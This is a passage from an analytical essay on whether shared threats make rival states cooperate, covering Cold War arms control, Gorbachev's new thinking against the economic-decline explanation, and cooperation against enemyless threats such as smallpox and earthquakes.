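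In *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), Arthur Stein argued that some agreements need more policing than others because they address a different kind of problem. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, states want to reach a particular result but each is tempted to cheat, so they have to define cheating and watch for it. In a dilemma of common aversions, states want to avoid a particular result, as the captains of two ships want to avoid a collision. Once they have agreed how to avoid it, neither gains by breaking the agreement.

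The hotline addressed a common aversion, in Stein's terms. Neither government wanted a war that began with a late or garbled message, and neither could gain much by secretly cutting the line. The test ban was closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a state that kept testing in secret might have built better weapons. States with a common aversion only need to coordinate to avoid the outcome they both fear, and they can do so while still competing with each other.

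The rivals continued their arms race after 1963. Both moved their nuclear tests underground and carried out hundreds more. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles able to reach the United States during the crisis, and more than a thousand by the end of the decade. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. So Moscow took the shared danger partly as a reason to build more weapons. By 1965 the superpowers were also on opposite sides of a growing war in Vietnam.

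The agreements did not settle who should govern Germany or whether communism should spread, and the two governments had not meant them to. They reduced the danger of an accidental nuclear war, which arguably made it safer for the two sides to keep competing. The political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested in 1965 that when both sides are confident neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller wars.

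A further obstacle to going beyond such measures was that many officials on both sides believed nuclear weapons kept the peace, because neither side would dare to attack. Gorbachev acknowledged in 1987 that some people sincerely considered the weapons a necessary evil, but he objected that deterrence was not infallible and that larger and more complex arsenals left more room for technical error, weakness and malice. People who accept his view of accidents may still doubt that disarmament is safer, since a state that hid a few bombs in a disarmed world would have an enormous edge. At Geneva, he and Reagan had nevertheless jointly declared that "nuclear war can not be won and should never be fought", as the National Security Archive quotes them. They still disagreed about whether missile defence made such a war more or less likely.

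### Cause and justification

Social scientists also call a supposed cause "endogenous" when it is partly a result of what it is meant to explain. A common threat is endogenous in this sense if leaders who have already decided to cooperate invoke it to persuade generals, allies and voters who still regard the rival as the enemy. A historian who finds a speech about a common threat just before an agreement can easily mistake the justification for the cause.

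Both alien speeches are open to this suspicion. Reagan told his story at Fallston at the end of a talk promoting student and teacher exchanges, which he and Gorbachev had already agreed on in principle. In Moscow, Gorbachev said that domestic policy determined Soviet foreign policy more than ever, and that the country needed lasting peace to concentrate on reform. He would have had reason to want better relations even if he had thought nuclear war very unlikely. Either man could still have sincerely feared a war while also finding that fear politically useful.

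Public statements are weak evidence that a shared threat caused leaders to cooperate, because leaders who cooperate for other reasons often claim to fear one too. As an invented example, suppose that 90 per cent of leaders who cooperate out of fear of a shared danger say so in public, and that 75 per cent of those who cooperate for other reasons make the same claim. Hearing the claim then multiplies the odds that fear was the cause by only 1.2. Now suppose that secret warnings about the danger, written before the decision, exist for 60 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Finding one would multiply the odds by six. This is why researchers prefer private papers written before the decision.

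The Chinese marshals' confidential assessment of the Soviet threat in 1969, two years before Kissinger's visit, is evidence of this better kind. Another sign is whether the agreed measures address the danger that leaders name. A government that fears accidental war has good reason to want a hotline, while a cultural exchange would do little to reduce that risk. Concessions such as accepting inspectors or abandoning a promising weapon are also evidence, because mere rhetoric about a threat would not require them. A change of mind among officials who had opposed any dealings with the rival is especially informative if it follows evidence of the danger, because they were not looking for an excuse to cooperate.

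If cooperation rises and falls with the danger under several leaders, the danger probably explains much of it. If cooperation begins with a new leader while the danger stays the same, the leader's own aims are a better explanation.

By these standards, the crisis over Cuba explains the hotline better than the test ban. Slow messages had been a real danger during the crisis, and the two governments agreed on a direct link within eight months, though specialists had suggested one before 1962. The test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and all three signatories had suspended testing for almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had been growing throughout. Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would hinder China's nuclear programme, so the superpowers had something closer to a common adversary. The crisis probably made both leaders keener to finish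 a treaty that each had other reasons to want.

The 1980s are harder to judge. Each superpower had been able to destroy the other for about two decades, so the arsenals alone cannot explain why the two governments cooperated in 1987 and not in 1983. But leaders' fear of the arsenals could change. In November 1983, sixteen months before Gorbachev took office, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets seemed so afraid of attack that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended one. He wrote this privately, when he had no agreement to promote, which suggests that at least some of the fear on the American side came before the cooperation.

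## Gorbachev's new thinking and the priority of global problems

Fear of nuclear war had grown in both Moscow and Washington by 1983, but only the Soviet government later rewrote its official ideology around that fear. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985, called the result new thinking. Its main idea was that some dangers threatened everyone and mattered more than the contest between capitalism and communism. Within six years the Soviet Union had given up its military hold on Eastern Europe, and its rivalry with the United States was over. If the shared danger caused this, it is among the strongest examples of a common threat reconciling rivals, but the Soviet economy was failing in the same years, which is another possible explanation.

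### Peaceful coexistence as class struggle

Lenin taught that capitalist states were bound to fight over markets and colonies, and that the first socialist state could not expect lasting peace with them. Nuclear weapons made this forecast frightening. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev told the party that war with the capitalist states was no longer inevitable. The party programme of 1961 then defined peaceful coexistence as a "specific form of class struggle". The Soviet Union would try to avoid a world war while it competed with the West economically, argued against it and armed revolutionary movements in poorer countries.

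The nuclear danger thus limited Soviet leaders' methods but did not change their aims. In the 1970s they saw no contradiction between signing arms treaties with Washington and arming its opponents in Angola. In 1981, little more than a year after sending troops into Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev told a party congress that it was madness to count on winning a nuclear war. The historian David Holloway, in *Moving to Globalization*, accepts that Gorbachev's predecessors had learned to be cautious, but thinks that Gorbachev went far beyond caution.

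### What the new texts claimed

Gorbachev developed the new doctrine in stages. According to Tribune's *Summary of the political report of the CPSU Central Committee* (1986), he told the 27th Party Congress on 25 February 1986 that it was meeting at an "abrupt turning point" for the country and the world. He described the world as divided but interdependent, and listed dangers, from nuclear war to pollution, that no state could deal with alone. He argued that Soviet and American security could only be mutual. The delegates also adopted a new party programme that no longer called peaceful coexistence a form of class struggle. But much of the speech was a conventional attack on imperialism.

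Eight months later he was blunter. The Kyrgyz novelist Chingiz Aitmatov had invited foreign writers and thinkers, including Arthur Miller and Alvin Toffler, to a forum at Lake Issyk-Kul in Soviet Central Asia. Gorbachev met them on 20 October 1986, a week after he and Reagan had come close to agreeing at Reykjavik to abolish nuclear weapons. *The Cultural Dream of Issyk-Kul* quotes him speaking of "the priority of universal human values". He said this did not mean denying class, group or national interests, but that those interests would lose their significance if nobody managed to prevent a nuclear war. In his recollections of the meeting, Gorbachev says he reminded his guests of Lenin's idea, written in 1899, that the interests of social development stood above those of the working class. Lenin was not recommending peace with capitalists, but a Soviet leader who wanted to change doctrine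 needed a text to cite in support.

Gorbachev's claim that day was only that survival is a condition of achieving anything else, so no government should risk nuclear war for the sake of communism or capitalism. The claim does not specify how to reduce that risk, so a general who believed that only strong deterrence prevented war could accept it and still ask for more missiles.

In his book *Perestroika* (1987), Gorbachev again described the core of new thinking as the priority of human values or, more precisely, of humankind's survival. He wrote that weapons of mass destruction had set an objective limit to class conflict between states. That November, in *October and Perestroika*, his speech for the revolution's seventieth anniversary, he asked whether capitalism could free itself of militarism. If it could, Lenin's main reason for expecting war would no longer hold. Holloway considers the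 abandonment of Lenin's analysis of imperialism the most important innovation in new thinking.

Gorbachev made a broader claim in *Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988*, delivered on 7 December. He argued that progress now depended on a consensus of all humanity, that states should take ideology out of their relations, and that every people was free to choose its own system. This argument put common interests before class interests even when nobody's survival was at stake. It also removed the justification for using Soviet troops to keep communist governments in power in Eastern Europe. Soviet scholars told the Los Angeles Times, in *A Break From 70 Years of Doctrine*, that this part of the speech was more far-reaching than the troop cuts that made the headlines.

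### Where the ideas came from

Little of Gorbachev's new thinking was original. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed just before his death. The manifesto urged people to learn to think in a new way, and to remember their humanity and forget the rest. Two years later 22 scientists, including three from the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the nuclear danger. At the Pugwash conferences that followed, Soviet and Western scientists regularly discussed arms control in private.

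The idea of "common security" came from a commission of politicians and experts led by Olof Palme, a former and future prime minister of Sweden. In its 1982 report, the commission responded directly to the security dilemma by arguing that nuclear-armed rivals cannot make themselves safe at each other's expense. One member, Georgy Arbatov, ran the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada.

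Other Soviet officials had reached similar conclusions. In 1984 Georgy Shakhnazarov, a Central Committee official, published an article arguing that no political aim could justify a nuclear war. He later advised Gorbachev, as did Anatoly Chernyaev, another party official, who helped write many of Gorbachev's speeches. Alexander Yakovlev, the ambassador to Canada, impressed Gorbachev when he visited the country in 1983, and soon returned to Moscow to run its leading institute of international affairs.

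Holloway warns against giving the institutes too much credit. They did not give Gorbachev a finished doctrine in 1985, and he worked out his ideas while trying to get the country out of its difficulties. His talks with foreign leaders helped persuade him that the Cold War could end, but serious talks began only in 1983, so they can't explain why he was receptive to begin with.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986 made the nuclear danger easier to imagine, but it did not produce the new doctrine, because it came two months after the party congress. Gorbachev said nothing in public for more than two weeks. He then went on television, compared the accident with the far greater disaster of a nuclear war, and extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, later wrote that after Chernobyl the nuclear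 danger stopped being abstract for Soviet people. The accident also made secrecy harder to defend. In September 1986 Moscow accepted compulsory inspections of military exercises on its own territory, which it had long resisted, though it was already moving in that direction.

Chernobyl was also an economic disaster. In a passage collected in QuoteWise's *Mikhail Gorbachev*, Gorbachev called it evidence of obsolete technology and of the old system's failure, and said it had knocked the country off its tracks. The accident therefore increased both his fear of nuclear weapons and his need to save money.

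### Ligachev against Shevardnadze

The Trotskyist publication WSWS quotes Foreign Minister Shevardnadze as telling a conference of Soviet diplomats on 25 July 1988 that the struggle between the two systems was no longer the determining tendency of the age. Peaceful coexistence was to replace class struggle in international relations rather than serve as one of its methods.

Yegor Ligachev, the second most powerful man in the party, answered in a speech in Gorky on 5 August. He insisted that international relations had a class character, and said that putting it any other way confused Soviet people and their friends abroad. He also said that work on global problems should not mean holding back social and national liberation movements. He was attacking the broader claim, which implied to Soviet allies in places like Nicaragua that their cause now came second. Nothing he said contradicted the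 narrow claim about survival.

Yakovlev publicly rebuffed Ligachev within days. According to Baruch Hazan, Shevardnadze's speech began a process that ended with a Central Committee meeting on 30 September and a leadership reshuffle. Ligachev had to take charge of agriculture, while Yakovlev took over international policy. Viktor Chebrikov, who had also objected, left his post as head of the KGB. Gorbachev had defeated his critics on doctrine, but there is little sign that the argument about global dangers had persuaded them.

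### Missiles, troops and tanks

Gorbachev backed his doctrine with substantial concessions. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington, which banned all their countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the June 1991 deadline the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Many of the Soviet missiles carried three warheads. Each side also let the other's inspectors into its missile bases.

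The terms were close to a "zero option" that Reagan had proposed in 1981, when many people in Washington expected Moscow to refuse it. To reach a deal, Gorbachev stopped asking for British and French missiles to be counted, and in February 1987 he dropped his demand that Reagan first accept limits on missile defence. He also gave up the Oka, a new missile whose range Soviet officers put at 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. The officers were furious, and the Soviet Union destroyed 239 Okas. In return, the United States gave up its Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes.

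The cuts he announced at the United Nations a year later required nothing from the West. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988) reported that the Soviet Union would reduce its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, about a tenth of the total, and withdraw six tank divisions from its allies' territory by 1991. It would also remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union. By NATO's count, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, then had 51,500 tanks in Europe and NATO had 16,424, so the Pact would still have about two and a half times as many after the cuts. But Gorbachev disbanded the kinds of units that an invasion of West Germany would have needed, including troops equipped for assault river crossings.

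### The case for economic decline

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that rising costs did more than new ideas to change Soviet policy. In the decade before 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Defence took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States more than eight million. Western firms were also pooling research across borders, which the Soviet Union could not do, so isolation did it more economic harm each year. This helps explain why Gorbachev opened the country to the West instead of closing it further, as Russian rulers had often done when they fell behind.

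Their best evidence is what Gorbachev told the Politburo, the party's top committee, in private on 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik. He said the country would lose another round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities." Sixteen days later, he spoke to Aitmatov's guests about universal human values.

The timing of the largest changes also fits. Gorbachev at first planned to increase military spending and tried to win in Afghanistan by escalating the war. He expected faster growth to pay for this, but the budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. He announced the unilateral military cuts in December 1988. When the Politburo later discussed publishing the true cost of defence, Gorbachev refused because it would have made the cuts look absurdly small.

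Brooks and Wohlforth also looked at officials who faced the same economy as Gorbachev but disliked the new ideas. Many accepted that the military burden had to fall. Ligachev complained that the economy could not breathe when defence took 18 per cent of national income. Dmitry Yazov, a defence minister who later joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev, said there had been no alternative to cutting back.

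### The case for ideas and networks

English argued in his book *Russia and the Idea of the West* that the ideas were older than the crisis. According to America's *Rethinking New Thinking*, the book describes an intellectual revolution after Stalin's death, when the economy was still growing quickly. It took place among reformers who looked to the West, many of them in research institutes founded in the 1950s and 1960s. English (2002) answered Brooks and Wohlforth in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, where he accuses them of privileging material causes. He thinks most Soviet leaders before Gorbachev were content to muddle through indefinitely, and that decline would not have made them change course.

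Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), traces particular decisions to contacts between Soviet and Western scientists. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing for a year and a half, while the United States went on testing. During the halt Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised him, arranged for American scientists to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Soviet leaders had refused to admit foreign inspectors for decades, and this visit, which private American citizens had proposed, helped end that refusal. Evangelista also credits such contacts with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet military power was growing at the time, so decline is a poor explanation for the treaty.

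The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile two months earlier, told the Moscow peace forum of February 1987 that the Soviet Union should stop making other arms agreements depend on limits to missile defence. Scientists close to the government had been saying that Moscow could defeat an American missile defence cheaply by building more missiles and decoys. Two weeks after the forum, Gorbachev dropped limits on missile defence as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). He probably had several reasons, but the scientists had shown him that he could do it safely.

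### Why decline did not dictate the concessions

Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) reply in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* that English is attacking a claim they never made. They hold that decline made cutting back the most likely response, though not the only possible one. They concede that they had not clearly separated the origin of the new ideas from their adoption as policy, and that their evidence concerns adoption. Evangelista agrees that economic pressure weakened the opposition to change. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely the Soviet Union was to take another course.

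English offers the plan of General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the general staff, as an alternative. Gareev wanted to abandon costly client states in the developing world, keep out of the war in Afghanistan and stop matching the American arsenal weapon for weapon. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that this plan also meant cutting back. In the interview where he described it, Gareev also called for a smaller army, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and a crash programme in military electronics. Brooks and Wohlforth doubt the electronics programme could have worked, because about 80 per cent of Soviet spending on science already went to the military.

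They are right that Gareev's plan would have saved money. But the plan also shows that a Soviet government could save money in several ways, only some of which would have calmed the West. Gareev also proposed cuts in civil defence, air defence and aircraft carriers, which were of little use for invading West Germany. Gorbachev chose to cut tanks and river-crossing units, and he announced the cuts publicly. A leader who believed that security had to be mutual would make that choice, because he would see the other side's fear as a danger to his own country.

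The INF Treaty is even harder to explain by cost. The missiles were already built, and scrapping them saved little compared with disbanding divisions. Most of the important concessions also came between February and July 1987, when, by Brooks and Wohlforth's own account, Gorbachev was still increasing military spending and hoping to compete on better terms. Decline can explain why he wanted to prevent another arms race, but not why he gave up the Oka missile over his generals' objections.

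Shakhnazarov thought that another leader could have kept the old system going. He wrote that if the Politburo had chosen Viktor Grishin or Grigory Romanov in 1985, the reforms might have followed a Chinese pattern, with the arms race and the division of Europe still in place. Holloway agrees that other policies were possible. He says the new ideas guided Gorbachev's choices, gave him a public reason for them, and reassured foreign governments about where they would lead.

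### Cause or justification

Brezhnev faced much the same nuclear arsenals as Gorbachev without giving up the class struggle. Yet the historian Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that no explanation works unless it centres on the nuclear revolution. One reason is that nuclear weapons made retreat safe. Although Gorbachev described these weapons as a threat to humanity, he could bring tank divisions home because thousands of warheads would still deter an attack. Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that this margin of safety made cutting back easier to accept.

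Gorbachev's private remarks to the Politburo point to economics as his motive, but English notes that stressing economic necessity was his best way of selling his proposals to sceptics such as Ligachev. If so, Gorbachev chose the argument most likely to persuade each audience, talking to the Politburo about money and to foreign writers about the survival of humanity. Neither set of remarks shows which reason mattered more to him.

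Gorbachev's decisions are a better guide to his motives. The halt to testing and the INF concessions reduced nuclear dangers or the secrecy around them, but saved little money. Concern about nuclear war probably influenced both, along with a wish for better relations with the West. The troop cuts of 1988 saved more and came when the budget was in trouble, so economic decline probably explains their timing, while new thinking explains which units he chose. The broad doctrine of universal values came last, after he had signed the INF Treaty, and partly justified a policy he was already following. Suri's *Explaining the End of the Cold War* likewise emphasizes both leaders and economic and social change.

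### A change on one side

The United States made no comparable revision. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. But he kept his missile defence programme, and NATO kept its policy of using nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war. Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, spent his first months in office reviewing policy towards Moscow while his advisers debated whether Gorbachev was sincere. The essay *U.S. Policy and the Revolutions of 1989* describes the transition from Reagan to Bush as one "from doves to hawks".

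Americans had less doctrine to change, since they had never officially described peace as a form of class struggle. Even so, if the shared danger had been the main cause, we would expect both governments to have changed by similar amounts, because the danger was about equally grave for both. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had a failing economy and Gorbachev, and these are likelier explanations for why its policy changed so much more.

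The case also shows that rivals can reach agreements without both believing that the shared danger matters more than their rivalry. Gorbachev came to believe this, and he was willing to accept terms that Washington would have liked even if it had cared only about relative advantage. The United States had to trust that he would keep his word, which its inspectors could check, but it did not have to share his belief. This is closer to one side accommodating the other than to two rivals joining forces.

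Such an arrangement depends heavily on the side that has changed, and many Russians came to believe that only their country had shown restraint and that it had suffered as a result. Gorbachev told allies he would not use force to save their governments, and by the end of 1989 almost all had fallen. The Soviet Union broke up two years later. Holloway wrote in the 2000s that Russians hardly used the term "new thinking" except to refer to Gorbachev's policies, which many considered a catastrophic failure. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that violated it.

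## Threats without an enemy: disease, disaster and climate

The dangers Gorbachev listed for the party congress in 1986 ranged from nuclear war to pollution. Unlike a nuclear war, which someone would have to order, pollution, earthquakes and viruses have no intent behind them. It isn't obvious whether this makes rivals more or less likely to cooperate in response.

One view is that rival states cooperate only when they share an enemy. A hostile state looks for gaps in its opponents' defences to attack, so each opponent has a reason to close its own. It also gives the rival governments someone to blame other than each other. Disease and climate change do neither, so on this view rivals will do little together about them and may blame each other.

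The opposite view is that an enemy can deliberately split its opponents, as Hitler did in 1939, while a virus cannot. Wartime allies also build up forces that they may later use to attack each other, which they could not do with vaccines. If these points matter most, states should find it easier to cooperate against a threat that has no enemy behind it.

### Random strikes and chosen targets

*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021), a review of game-theoretic research, counts nature as a possible common enemy. It describes one group of models in which a threat encourages cooperation by making each player's effort more critical. The danger D had this effect in the game introduced earlier, whatever its source.

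An earlier model suggests that the source of the threat does matter. *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) describes two defenders who share something valuable, such as a coastline that floods as a whole if the sea breaks through anywhere. Each can pay to protect its own part. If the single attack hits an unprotected part, both lose everything. A natural threat strikes at random, while an intelligent attacker sees which part is unprotected and strikes there. The table applies the model's formulas to a made-up case in which the shared resource is worth 10 and defending costs 6.

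| What happens | Value to a state, natural threat | Value to a state, intelligent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Both defend | 4 | 4 |
| Only the other state defends | 5 | 0 |
| Only this state defends | −1 | −6 |
| Neither defends | 0 | 0 |

Against a natural threat, the states are again in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by not defending, getting 5 instead of 4 if the other defends and 0 instead of −1 if it doesn't. Against an attacker, a state that fails to defend when the other does gets 0 instead of 4. The attacker therefore punishes shirking, which no court does among states. But it is also stable for neither state to defend, and a state will defend only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same.

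The result reverses when the cost of defence is low. If defence costs 4, a state facing nature does better by defending even when the other does nothing, because the blow lands on its own part half the time. Against an intelligent attacker, defending alone is still useless. De Jaegher and Hoyer compare this to neighbours who would each install a cheap fire alarm against accidents, but see no point in being the only one to do so when an arsonist picks unprotected houses. The journal version, *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2014), adds that the attacker's intelligence matters only if the attacker sees the defenders commit first and cannot commit itself to striking at random.

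The attacker in this model can't offer anyone a separate peace, so the model leaves out the main way a real enemy divides its opponents. It also seems to me that the incentive to cooperate in the table comes from the certainty that damage will reach whoever is unprotected, rather than from the attacker's will as such. A contagious disease has no intent but can come close to that certainty, because it keeps spreading until it runs out of people to infect.

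### The water tank at Robbers Cave

The experiment people most often cite to show that shared problems can make rivals cooperate took place at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought some twenty boys, aged about eleven, to Robbers Cave State Park for three weeks. They divided the boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and had them compete in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups were soon trading insults and raiding each other's cabins.

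Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961), in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, describe how they then tried to make peace between the groups. At first they simply brought the boys together seven times, for meals, films and Fourth of July firecrackers. The last meeting ended with the boys throwing mashed potatoes at each other.

Next the staff created a water shortage. They shut the valve on the camp's tank, put two boulders over it and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. Then they asked for volunteers to find the fault. The groups searched separate stretches of the pipeline and met, thirsty, at the tank, where boys from both took turns pulling at the sacking. When the water ran, the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had brought no canteens. At supper that evening the two groups threw food at each other again.

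Several more shared tasks followed. The groups split part of the cost of hiring the film *Treasure Island*, and the staff pretended that a truck needed for fetching food would not start. Sherif reports in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that by the end one group chose 23 per cent of its friends from the other side, up from almost none, and the other group chose 36 per cent. The share of very harsh judgements, such as calling everyone in the other group sneaky, fell from 21 to 1.5 per cent in one group and from 36.5 to 6 per cent in the other. Sherif credited the whole series of tasks, since one emergency had clearly not been enough.

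He had deliberately avoided a common enemy. He had used one at his first camp, in 1949, and thought it effective, but objected that uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run. The water shortage still suggested a possible enemy, because the staff told the boys that vandals had tampered with the system in the past. They said this so that the boys would not blame the adults.

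Sherif said little about his second camp, held in New York State in 1953. The boys made friends before the staff divided them into Panthers and Pythons, and the two groups would not turn on each other. Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, recounts that staff pulled down a tent in the hope that one group would blame the other. The boys arguably found a common enemy in the psychologists. Both teams accused the staff of favouritism, and one boy found a notebook of observations confirming a rumour that the camp was an experiment.

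For the 1954 camp, the team picked athletic boys and kept the groups apart from the start. *Them and Us* (2018), a review in the Dublin Review of Books of Perry's book on the camps, reports that Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who worked on the 1953 study, thought the staff had steered the boys into conflict and then out of it. According to the review, reconciliation also stalled in 1949 and many boys went home with grudges, which contradicts Sherif's claim that the common enemy had worked.

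Even a flawless version of the study would be weak evidence about states. The boys had been quarreling over prizes for only a few days, and adults ran the camp, whereas rival states have no one above them. The staff also designed each task so that neither group could manage it alone, but governments facing an epidemic can usually do something by themselves, such as closing a border. Most importantly, the Rattlers had no reason to fear that the Eagles would use the water to destroy them, while a state might fear that a rival will use what it gains from cooperation that way.

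### Rival firms and an uncertain economy

Laboratory studies can hold everything constant except the source of the threat. Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, put 120 people into groups of three for a 20-round game. In each round, the players decided how much of their money to put into a common fund, which grew by half before they shared it equally. Each contribution also reduced the risk that the group would fail and lose its recent earnings. All groups played by the same rules, but half read that rival businesses might outcompete their firm, and the other half read that it might go bankrupt in an uncertain economy.

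Players facing rival firms contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money than players facing an impersonal threat. The gap narrowed as the danger grew, though the evidence for this was borderline, and the gap was no longer significant at the highest threat levels. If that pattern holds more widely, whether a threat comes from an enemy matters most when the threat is mild. An earlier experiment by Jordan and colleagues, which Barclay and Benard discuss, found no difference between competing with another group and working toward an impersonal target.

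An uncertain economy is also a poor stand-in for nature, because it consists of people's actions. And the players were colleagues in an imaginary firm, so the study shows how an outside threat affects partners rather than enemies. One finding is relevant to governments. Players could pay to make the danger look worse than it was, and the highest-ranking players spent more on this than the others when the threat was a rival firm, but not when it was the economy.

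### How the Cold War rivals helped to eradicate smallpox

The campaign against smallpox is the best example of rival states cooperating against a threat that is not an enemy. The severe form of the disease killed about 30% of those who caught it. The Soviet Union had walked out of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1949 and had only recently returned when the member states met in Minneapolis in 1958. There, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that they eradicate smallpox worldwide. He flattered his American hosts by quoting Thomas Jefferson, who had written to Edward Jenner, the English pioneer of vaccination, that future nations would know the disease only from history.

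Moscow had a practical reason for the proposal. Soviet doctors had stopped smallpox from spreading at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it back from Asia, so the country had to keep vaccinating. The Soviet government offered the WHO 25 million doses of vaccine, and the organisation adopted the goal in 1959. Progress was slow because the WHO had little money for smallpox and put much of its effort into a malaria campaign that the United States had championed and largely paid for.

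American policy changed in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson backed smallpox eradication and agreed to fund a campaign in west and central Africa. The following year the WHO's members narrowly approved a larger programme with a budget of about $2.4 million a year. The WHO's director-general, Marcelino Candau, doubted that the programme would succeed and wanted an American in charge. D. A. Henderson, the epidemiologist who got the job, later said Candau wanted the United States to take the blame for the failure he expected.

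When the smallpox eradication programme began in 1967, 10 to 15 million people a year were catching the disease. The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine over two decades, far more than any other country. The United States gave about 190 million, along with money and many of the epidemiologists. An American company supplied a forked needle that let each batch of vaccine protect about four times as many people. When vaccine ran short in Nigeria, the American doctor William Foege found that he could stop outbreaks by vaccinating the people around each case instead of the whole population. Soviet and American specialists used this method in the same countries while their governments backed opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

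The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977, when Somalia was at war with Ethiopia and the Soviet Union was arming Ethiopia. A commission certified in December 1979 that smallpox had been eradicated. The WHO's members declared the eradication on 8 May 1980, less than five months after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan.

The superpowers could cooperate against smallpox despite their rivalry partly because neither had to trust the other very much. Officials could count and test donated vaccine, and a dose protected someone even if the other side later pulled out. Most of the work took place in third countries under the WHO, so neither government had to open a laboratory or a military base to its rival. Doctors could also check the results, because smallpox had no animal host and caused a visible rash, so an outbreak could not easily stay hidden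 for long.

The United States and the Soviet Union also stood to save money by eradicating smallpox. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from a disease it no longer had, more than the campaign received in all international aid between 1967 and 1979. No country could safely stop vaccinating until the virus had disappeared everywhere, so even a rich country could not end this expense by eliminating the disease only at home. The rivals could also compete for credit. The Soviet Union had its own eradication campaign to compare with the American one against malaria, and Soviet vaccine won it goodwill in India and elsewhere.

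Smallpox was part of the arms race despite the campaign to eradicate it. The Soviet Union donated most of the vaccine, but Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that it had also made tons of the virus for use in weapons. He said Soviet commanders saw eradication as an opportunity, because people would no longer be vaccinated.

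### Earthquakes and old enemies

Natural disasters are a different kind of test because they usually strike one rival at a time. On 17 August 1999 an earthquake near the Turkish city of İzmit killed more than 17,000 people. Greece and Turkey had almost gone to war over an uninhabited islet three years earlier, but Greece was among the first countries to send rescuers. Three weeks later an earthquake in Athens killed 143 people, and Turkey sent rescuers. That December Greece stopped blocking Turkey's candidacy for the European Union.

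In *Avalanches and Olive Branches*, Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski (2011) compare Greece and Turkey with India and Pakistan. They argue that public compassion after an earthquake can make it politically damaging for leaders to stay hostile, which promotes better relations. They explain the different outcome between India and Pakistan by arguing that routine violence, including violence between communities, discourages the public from supporting such a change. After an earthquake killed more than 70,000 people in Pakistan in 2005, India sent supplies and the two countries opened crossing points in divided Kashmir. But Pakistan would accept Indian helicopters only without Indian crews, and India refused to send them without crews.

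The timing weakens the case that the earthquakes caused Greece and Turkey to cooperate. Their foreign ministers, George Papandreou and İsmail Cem, had agreed in June 1999, before either earthquake, to start talks on subjects such as tourism and the environment. Ilan Kelman, who has studied many such cases, concludes in *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012) that disasters may speed up diplomacy already under way for other reasons but do not create it. The Greek-Turkish case fits this conclusion well. The earthquakes gave both ministers a friendlier public but did not bring the disputes over Cyprus and the Aegean any closer to resolution.

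On average, disasters may have the opposite effect. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, studied rivals from 1900 to 2010 and found that sudden disasters shortened the time between their militarised disputes. The effect was strongest where the rivals had serious internal strife and several other rivalries. They suggest that leaders who handle a disaster badly start disputes abroad to distract the public. This is better evidence of what usually happens than two cases are, but it doesn't rule out exceptions like Greece and Turkey. Ide, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *De-escalation and Diplomacy*, complain that researchers have mostly looked at how disasters raise the risk of conflict, and argue that they should also consider whether disasters can reduce it.

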